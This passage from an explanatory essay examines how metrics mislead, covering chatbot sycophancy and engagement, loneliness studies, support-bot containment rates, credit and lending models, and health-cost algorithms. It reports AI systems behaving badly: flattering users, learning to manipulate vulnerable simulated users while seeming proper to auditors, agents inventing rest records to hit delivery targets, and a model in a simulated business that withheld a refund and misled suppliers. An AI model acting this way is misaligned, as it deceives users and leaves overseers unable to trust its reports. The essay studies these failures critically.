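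So the experiment favoured a product that the public rejected within a weekend. One likely reason is that a person in an A/B test sees a compliment in isolation and may believe it, whereas people comparing screenshots online can see that the model praises everyone in the same way. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it would do less for someone who has enjoyed months of encouragement in a false belief and is still satisfied.

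A/B tests also average results over all users, so they are poor at detecting harm to a few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people. Even harm to all seven would hardly change the average rating.

Training on feedback may even lead a model to treat such people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from users simulated by language models. When as few as 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. But a company that checked a random sample of such a model's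 conversations would find almost nothing wrong.

### After the rollback

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, as the default for hundreds of millions of people. GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

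The earliest warnings had come in March, in a wave of emails that read like praise. People wrote to Altman and other leaders about incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they felt understood them as no person ever had. To his credit, Altman asked colleagues to look into it, even though a satisfaction survey would have counted them all as delighted customers.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had been discussing suicide with the chatbot. Its replies periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and his parents have sued. Cases collected by journalists cannot establish how many crises ChatGPT caused, because some of these people might have become ill anyway.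 They also cannot establish how common such crises were among the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI did not know the scale of the problem either. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Human review is also limited by how much people can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group who were supposed to search millions of messages and could not keep up.

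OpenAI changed its process, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release reviews and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

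In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI was now trying to increase daily use, which it had good reason to think a sycophantic model could raise. HH had stood out in April partly because people came back to it daily. A growth target is not sinister, and more people may well use a chatbot every day because it has improved.

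### What OpenAI counts as success

OpenAI had set out its position two months before the memo, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said it tracked how regularly people came back, and took their return as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

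Bing's engineers adopted sessions per user as a metric because they reasoned that people return more often to a search engine they find useful. That reasoning is fairly safe for search, since people don't usually visit a search engine for company. A chatbot can bring someone back by being useful or by being admiring, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish the two.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Newsday. A later *Journal* article suggests that user approval remained important. ziyunli's notes on the article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quote it as saying that Altman's memo referred to the kind of user signals that had made GPT-4o popular. ChatGPT had collected these signals by asking users, millions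 of times a day, to choose between two replies. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices had shown little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. Users could therefore like a model much better when it was hardly any more capable, although some of what they liked may have been a harmless change of tone.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Later that year, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people were using the chatbot more often and in more varied ways. The data come from Signals, a programme OpenAI designed to show who uses AI, where adoption is accelerating and what people use it for.

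Those are sensible questions for adoption statistics, but the answers could improve because a chatbot became more sycophantic. There is also some doubt about OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges such counts can include one person more than once if they have several accounts or devices.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

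The GPT-4o episode suggests that people reward flattery, but it is weak evidence on its own because so many things changed in that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

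The team then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic version and half a critical one.

| Outcome after one conversation | Sycophantic version compared with critical version |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 8% higher |
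| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |

A product team would normally collect something like the first three rows. It would have no reason to ask about the last two, and the other person in the quarrel does not use the product.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read one reply, then wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

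The study's main weakness is that its live experiment compared a sycophantic model with a critical one. According to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sycophantic model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other model to treat them as the reverse. People who have just been told that they behaved immorally may rate the chatbot poorly, so the 13% difference may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. The disputes in the live experiment were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as agreement. They also measured only whether people said they would return, not whether they did. The test of HH did measure behaviour, but the public knows its result only through employees' accounts.

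Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral comparison by having a second model remove any affirming language from the answers before participants saw them. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

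The same team assigned 1,364 people either to a group with no chatbot or to one of the three chatbots, which they talked to about personal problems 12 times in three weeks. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think they were less satisfied because friends seem less understanding when compared with a chatbot that always seems understanding.

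This result deserves some caution because the effect is small, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the team chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Sycophancy made no significant difference to intellectual humility. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that party's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have arisen because a critical chatbot makes people more willing to apologise, rather than because a flattering one makes them less willing. The evidence that people prefer sycophancy looks stronger than the evidence on how much it harms them.

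It is also evidence against one popular remedy, letting users pick the chatbot's personality, because most of these people chose the flattering one.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Chatbot companies track use as well as approval, and OpenAI helped to produce some of the most awkward evidence about use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

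None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. How much people chose to use the chatbot did predict the outcomes, and the heaviest users did consistently worse, whichever version they had.

A company that measures success by minutes of use would regard these people as its best customers, but the study doesn't show that the extra use harmed them. The researchers didn't assign participants to heavy or light use, and people may turn to a chatbot more often when their month is going badly. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a bereavement in the second week. Everybody in the study used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the average person would have been better off without one. Loneliness and chatbot use probably influence each other. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking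 countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may make them lonelier.

Random assignment avoids this problem. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment by the research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults. Talking to a chatbot left people feeling better about the conversation but possibly lonelier.

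Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. Of these, 306 were paid to stop for two weeks and 319 for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

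Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Participants also reported meeting more people in person, and they worked no fewer hours. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or on psychological well-being more broadly.

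Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than as a friend. It was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges that used to come with practical tasks, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described this, though in 42% of the written responses, participants reported little or no change in their social lives.

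If the explanation is right, even OpenAI's better metric has a problem. Someone who gets a good recipe in 20 seconds has left having done what they came for, but the phone call they didn't make to their mother isn't recorded anywhere.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, the same weakness that Meta alleged in Project Mercury. A larger share of people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which would bias the comparison if the loneliest members of one group were more likely to leave. The result for loneliness was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.028). If time spent on ChatGPT caused the harm, one would expect people who used it for more minutes a day to benefit more from giving it up. They did not, although people who had held an account for longer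 did.

### Customers who give up

Businesses that put chatbots on their help pages usually want something other than long visits. They want fewer calls to human staff, who are expensive. A common success metric is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person:

containment rate = conversations that never reach a human ÷ all conversations with the bot

A conversation can end because the bot solved the problem or because the customer gave up, and the formula counts both as contained. In the invented example below, a company makes the "speak to a person" button harder to find, and a hundred customers who would have reached a human give up instead.

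| Invented figures, per 1,000 customers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| Customer gives up | 200 | 300 |
| Human takes over and solves it | 300 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Problems solved | 800 | 700 |

Containment rises by ten percentage points and the company pays for a third fewer human conversations, although the bot has not improved. If some of the people who gave up try again the next day and give up again, those conversations also count as contained, and the rate rises a little more.

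Vendors can have a direct financial stake in counting a customer's silence as success. When the software company Intercom launched its customer-service bot, Fin, in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each "resolution", which included cases where the customer left without asking for more help as well as cases where the customer confirmed that the answer had helped. Silence is a reasonable sign of success for a question about opening hours, since few people thank a bot, but a much weaker one for a question about a missing refund. In a 2023 report on chatbots in banking, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described customers stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person.

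The best-known case is Klarna, the Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, with satisfaction on a par with human agents and 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost in organising this work, and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant. Its early figures may all have been correct, but repeat inquiries can fall because the first answer worked or because customers gave up asking, and satisfaction scores usually come only from the people who fill in the form.

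### Agents that have to hit a target

In all these cases, people chose the metric and the system affected it more or less blindly. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with access to files, email or other software, can be told what the metric is and look for ways to raise it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 40 simulated workplace tasks. Each task gives the agent a KPI to reach and a rule or safety requirement that stands in the way. In one version of each task, the instructions effectively order the agent to deliver the result regardless. In the other, nobody asks for misconduct and the agent is only under pressure to meet the KPI. Comparing the two shows whether an agent breaks the rules only when ordered to or also on its own initiative.

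Across 12 models, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the models fell between 30% and 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate despite being one of the most capable models tested, so more capable models did not always behave better. When the researchers later asked models to assess what they had done, the models often classed it as unethical, so a lack of knowledge about the rules doesn't explain the results. The models date from 2025, and current ones may have quite different rates, but the wide range suggests that the behaviour depends a good deal on how developers train a model.

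The testing company Andon Labs saw something similar in a simulated business, where AI agents run a vending machine for a year and are scored on the money in the bank at the end. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record, although it had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and had misled suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance, and it showed signs of recognising that the business was a simulation, so this is not good evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

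Training towards a commercial target can have the same effect without any such instruction. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14%. On social media, engagement rose 7.5% and disinformation rose 188.6%, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models in both tasks to stay truthful. The audiences were again language models, and small models wrote the posts, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real marketing.

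An agent can also write the records that people use to check it, which a feed or a ranking algorithm generally cannot. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, agents schedule lorries to meet a demanding on-time delivery target, which drivers' compulsory rest breaks make harder to meet. Some agents invented the rest records. A manager who checked would see an excellent on-time rate and a complete set of rest logs. To find the problem, the manager would need evidence that the agent could not edit, such as data from the lorries' tachographs.

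## Lending: when the default rate falls because good borrowers are refused

A manager can catch invented rest logs by comparing them with a tachograph, but a lender has no similar way to check whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem.

### How a credit model is trained and judged

A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, which usually means falling several months behind on payments. To build one, a lender records what it knew when the borrower applied for each past loan, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower later defaulted. A computer program then looks for the combination of facts that best separates the people who defaulted from those who repaid. When somebody new applies, the model uses the same kinds of facts to estimate their chance of default, and the lender approves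 the loan if that chance is below a cutoff.

Before launch, lenders test the model on past loans that they left out of the training data. A common measure is how often the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. After launch, lenders watch the default rate.

Both measures use only loans the lender made. A lender can wrongly approve someone who will default or wrongly refuse someone who would have repaid, but it sees only the first kind of mistake.

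*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judge chose whom to release.

The gap also affects the next model. Suppose a bank's managers lent to people with irregular incomes only after a convincing interview. The bank's records would show that these borrowers repay well, and a model trained on those records would approve other people with irregular incomes without an interview. If the managers had refused everyone with an irregular income, the records would not show whether such people repay.

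### An example with 930 hidden mistakes

Suppose a lender would approve 6,000 applicants, of whom 5% would default. It then adopts a new model that also refuses 1,000 of them, 7% of whom would have defaulted.

| Invented figures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Defaults | 300 | 230 |
| Default rate | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Additional people refused who would have repaid | – | 930 |

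The default rate falls, so the model looks better. The 1,000 refusals prevent 70 defaults but also turn away 930 people who would have repaid, and none of these refusals is recorded as an error. A real lender could not fill in the bottom row, because it would not know which of the people it refused would have repaid.

The model does identify riskier borrowers, since refusing 1,000 people at random would have left the default rate at about 5%. But refusing any group with an above-average default rate will lower the overall rate, even if nearly everyone in the group would repay. A lender that cared only about its default rate could keep lowering it this way until it had hardly any customers.

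The lender may lose money too. If it makes $100 on each repaid loan and loses $800 on each default, the 930 good loans would have earned $93,000 and the 70 defaults would have lost $56,000, so refusing all 1,000 costs the lender $37,000. Refusing them would save the lender money only if a default cost more than about 13 times the profit on a good loan (930 ÷ 70 ≈ 13.3). Defaults on some loans do cost that much, and refusing those loans makes commercial sense, but the 930 people still go without a loan they would have repaid.

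### Estimating the missing outcomes

The most direct way to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them at random. Without such an experiment, researchers can sometimes estimate this from differences between the people who make the decisions.

Suppose a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random. A lenient officer approves 80 of every 100 and a strict one approves 60. The outcomes of the lenient officer's 80 loans are all known, so a researcher can remove the 20 that the model scores as riskiest and compare the remaining 60 with the strict officer's 60, which came from a similar group of applicants. If fewer of the remaining 60 defaulted, the model's selection was better than the strict officer's.

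Kleinberg and colleagues made this kind of comparison for New York City bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that a model could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. So a model may reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

The method can't show what would have happened to the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It also needs decision-makers who differ, and a fully automated lender applies one model and one cutoff to everyone. Automation can make lending more consistent while removing the accidental variation that made the lender's mistakes measurable.

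Another common correction is to give extra weight to the approved borrowers who most resemble the refused ones. If a lender approved one in four applicants of a certain type, the analyst counts each approved borrower of that type four times. This doesn't work for types of applicant the lender always refused, because there are no approved borrowers to count. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such corrections often fail for this reason when labels are selective, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

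The paper suggests using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. If loan officers consistently refuse the same kind of applicant, the analyst assumes they are right and trains the model on that assumption. This is sensible if the officers agree because they are skilled, but if they agree because of a shared prejudice, the model will learn it and still appear accurate when tested against the same filled-in outcomes.

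### When bad loans still look good

Lending to too many people can also lower the default rate for a while, because loans take time to go wrong. For example, a lender might make two-year loans, of which 1% normally default in the first year and 5% in the second. It then doubles its lending by accepting weaker applicants, and the new loans default at 1.2% in the first year and 9% in the second.

| Invented figures | Normal year | First year of expansion | Second year of expansion |
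|---|---|---|---|
| New loans | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Loans from the year before | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Defaults on new loans | 100 | 240 | 240 |
| Defaults on loans from the year before | 500 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Defaults as a share of all these loans | 3.0% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

In the first year of expansion, lending doubles and the default rate falls, even though the new loans are much worse. Competent lenders track each year's loans separately for this reason, but a manager with an annual bonus has less incentive to do so.

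Early repayment can also hide borrowers' inability to pay. Before 2008, many US lenders made subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. While house prices were rising, borrowers who couldn't keep up with the payments could often sell the house or take out a new mortgage. Either way, the old loan closed as repaid in full. When prices fell, these options disappeared, and borrowers who would once have repaid early began to default.

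Investors' statistical models had a further weakness. Lenders were selling many of their mortgages to investors in bundles, a practice known as securitisation. The investors estimated the risk from reported facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer might also know something that wasn't reported, such as that the borrower's job was insecure. A bank has good reason to act on this if it will keep the loan for 30 years, but much less if it will sell the loan next month.

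Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation increased, a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default. A model fitted to the years with little securitisation predicted too few defaults in the years with a lot. The error was systematic and occurred among the borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most. Borrowers with a given credit score were riskier in 2006 than in 1998, because lenders had less reason by then to turn away those with insecure jobs.

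Rajan and colleagues found that investors' reliance on the reported facts gave lenders a reason to find borrowers who looked good on those facts, which made the facts less informative. This is worse than a model going out of date, and it is one of the more expensive forms of Goodhart's law. This incentive probably isn't the whole explanation, since default models have also failed in periods when private firms securitised almost no mortgages, and a fall in house prices will cause errors in any model fitted while prices were rising.

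### Zillow's home-buying losses

A company that buys things at prices set by a model can have a similar problem. Zillow, a US property website, ran a service called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold houses. According to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the business depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead.

In the third quarter of 2021, revenue at Zillow's home-buying division was about $1.2 billion, 534% higher than a year earlier, though Covid had depressed the earlier figure. In the same results, Zillow Group (2021) announced that the division had lost $422 million before tax and that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of the company's staff. The loss included a write-down of about $304 million, because Zillow had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for. The company expected to lose another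 $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet bought.

This loss did not appear in revenue because it was on houses Zillow still owned. The company bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* says that Zillow had paused buying two weeks before the announcement, citing a lack of capacity. That explanation made it sound as if the company's problem was too much business.

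Fast buying may have been a warning. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and Zillow's model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The model is right on average. But the first owner will probably refuse the offer and the second will gladly accept, so Zillow buys one house and overpays by $20,000. If the model starts to overvalue all houses, more owners accept, and purchases rise because of the error.

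Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, instead blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which had been extreme during the pandemic. Both explanations could be true, since a company that makes larger errors in both directions will still mostly buy the houses it has overvalued.

Zillow discovered its mistake within months because it owned the houses and had to value them in its accounts, but a lender's accounts don't include the borrowers it refused.

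### Borrowers who never default and never get out of debt

A low default rate also doesn't show that the approved borrowers are doing well. Someone can pay a credit card company every month for ten years, never default and still owe most of what they borrowed.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit card market study* (2016) found that customers who defaulted were extremely unprofitable, and that card companies acted quickly when someone missed a payment. Customers who stayed in debt were profitable, and most companies did not routinely step in to help them. In 2014 about two million people used an average of at least 90% of their credit limit over the year while paying interest. Another 1.6 million repeatedly made only the minimum payment. Around 650,000 had been in persistent debt for at least three years in a row. Not all of them were in financial trouble, but the regulator worried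 that they had little protection against events such as illness or redundancy.

In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority introduced rules with a simpler definition. A customer is in persistent debt if, over 18 months, they have paid more in interest, fees and charges than they have repaid of the debt itself.

A customer can easily meet this definition without missing a payment. UK rules let card companies set the minimum monthly payment as low as 1% of the balance plus interest and charges. On a balance of £1,000 with interest of 2% a month, the minimum payment covers £20 of interest and repays £10 of the debt. Both amounts fall in proportion to the balance, so after 18 months of minimum payments the customer has paid twice as much in interest as they have repaid of the debt. Anyone who pays only this minimum at an interest rate above 1% a month, or about 13% a year, pays more in interest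 than they repay of the debt.

After 18 months, the card company must prompt the customer to pay more, and it usually sends a reminder at 27 months. At 36 months it must propose a way to clear the debt, normally within three or four years. If the customer can't afford that, the company must help, for example by reducing or cancelling the interest. The regulator expected the rules to save customers between £310 million and £1.3 billion a year at their peak. These savings would reduce the companies' revenue, which partly explains why they hadn't taken these steps voluntarily.

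The evidence on whether the rules worked is mixed. The regulator's own evaluation found that the share of card accounts in persistent debt fell from 7% in 2018 to 3% by early 2023 (EconoTimes, *UK Persistent-Debt Rates Rise Again After Falling to 3%, FCA Says*, November 2026). But many households also paid off card debt during the pandemic, when there was less to spend money on, so the rules were not the only cause of the fall. Preliminary data now show the share rising again.

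StepChange's *Credit cards, financial difficulty and persistent debt* (2026), a briefing from a British debt charity, argues that the rules saved many people money but act too late. In a 2022 survey of clients whom card companies had contacted about persistent debt, 7% said the contact had improved their situation and 36% said it had made things worse. Some had borrowed more to make the higher payments the companies had requested by letter. People who go to a debt charity are worse off than the average cardholder, so these percentages don't describe everyone who got a letter.

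A gentler remedy improved a metric without helping borrowers. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial on 40,700 credit cards at a large UK lender. For one group, the screen for setting up automatic payments no longer offered the option of paying just the minimum each month. People in that group chose much larger automatic payments, which would have looked like success to a team tracking only that figure. Their total repayments and debt did not change, mostly because they made smaller manual payments to compensate. A few more people fell into arrears, because fewer set up automatic payments at all.

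From August 2019, Quebec required new credit cards to have a minimum payment of at least 5% of the balance, and it raised the minimum for older cards in steps from 2% to 5%. *Evaluating Credit Card Minimum Payment Restrictions* (Allen, Boutros and Guttman-Kenney, 2026) compared the province with a weighted combination of eight others. After five years, average card debt carried from month to month was 19% lower. The number of borrowers falling at least 30 days behind was 15% higher, with no clear rise in the number more than 90 days behind. Credit limits were 9% lower, and lenders issued fewer new cards.

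A lender that judged the Quebec policy by late payments would have thought it harmful, even though customers owed a good deal less. It is harder to say whether customers were better off. The policy probably helped people who kept borrowing out of habit, but it may have hurt those who needed a larger credit limit to get through a month without work.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including its use of AI models. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest had used such models since 2014. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office describes the allegations in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), and several involve the selective labels problem.

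Earnest used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults among people who attended a particular college, to help decide who got a loan and on what terms. The rate may well help predict defaults, but using it penalises a careful borrower for the defaults of other people from the same college. According to the state, this was more likely to harm Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

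Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The lender's own data can never show that such a rule is wrong, because nobody it excludes gets a loan. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. A model trained on staff approvals rather than repayment will copy the staff's mistakes, and it will look very accurate if the lender tests it by how often it agrees with the staff.

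Finally, the state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, meaning a much worse effect on one group than on others, even if nobody intended it. Such a test is useful here because it can compare approval rates, and a lender knows whether each applicant was approved. Suppose that 1,200 of the 6,000 borrowers in the earlier example belonged to a minority group, and that 400 of the 1,000 people the new model refused came from it. The group would lose a third of its loans, while everyone else would lose an eighth. The default rate would still be 4.6%. A difference in approval rates doesn't prove that the refused people would have repaid, but it gives the lender a reason to check whether they would have.

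Earnest agreed to stop using both the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, to write policies for its use of AI, and to report regularly to the state. Because it settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The payment is small for a lender, so the required changes probably matter more.

Enforcement of this kind now depends heavily on the states. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, an analysis by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the Earnest case as the latest example of states acting after the federal government scaled back enforcement. A lender that operates only in less active states may therefore face little outside pressure to examine whom its model refuses.

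### When a lower default rate is good news

Lenders can reasonably object that they adopt new models because the models predict better, which ought to reduce defaults. Suppose the lender in the first example refuses the same 1,000 people but approves 1,000 others whom its old model had turned away, and these default at 4%. It now has 270 defaults on 6,000 loans. That rate of 4.5% is slightly better than the 4.6% it got by making fewer loans, and the lender still makes as many loans as before. It refuses 930 people who would have repaid, but it approves 960 new borrowers who do repay.

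Traditional credit models appear to refuse some borrowers who would repay. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael studied an online lender that used information beyond the usual credit record. They estimated that its borrowers would have been 70% more likely to be refused under a traditional model. The people who benefited most had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. The lender supplied the data, which calls for some caution, but it had lent to these people, so the researchers could observe whether they repaid instead of guessing what refused applicants would have done.

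Refusals can also lead to more refusals. People with thin credit files, which record little history of borrowing, are hard to assess, and a refusal gives them no chance to add to the file. Blattner and Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that US credit scores are less reliable for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their files contain less information. A small first loan would add some of the missing information, which a better algorithm can do little to make up for.

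Card companies often start such customers on a low limit, perhaps £250, and raise it if they keep up their payments. StepChange accepts that this helps people with little credit history borrow, but says it can also draw those who are already struggling deeper into debt. The Financial Conduct Authority found that about a quarter of the cards opened in 2013 in the higher-risk part of the UK market were in serious or severe arrears a year later.

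## Health care: when cost, denial and accuracy figures improve and patients do worse

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hospitals and insurers usually have more evidence about people who miss out on care, because those people still see doctors, fill prescriptions and eventually recover or die, and most of this is recorded. These records can still mislead, since a patient's costs may be low because she is healthy or because she isn't getting treatment.

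### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. Places are limited, so they use software to choose who gets one. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the reasonable view that sick people need expensive care. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme.

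The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit of its accuracy would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with how ill the patients were, using diagnoses and test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

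This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. People get less care when they can't take time off work or reach a clinic, or when their doctors treat them differently. The algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for these patients, even though they did not need less help.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would rise to 46.5% without the bias. They simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two people to swap were equally ill. The simulation assumes the hospital knows exactly how ill everybody is. A real programme has to predict it, so the team also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when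 a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The comparison between these models is probably the better guide to what a hospital would gain by changing the target.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by 84%.

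A model that predicts cost can also make neglect last longer. If a hospital neglects a group of patients this year, it spends less on them. Next year's model may therefore rank them as low-risk and leave them out of the programme that might have helped.

### AI note-taking and larger bills

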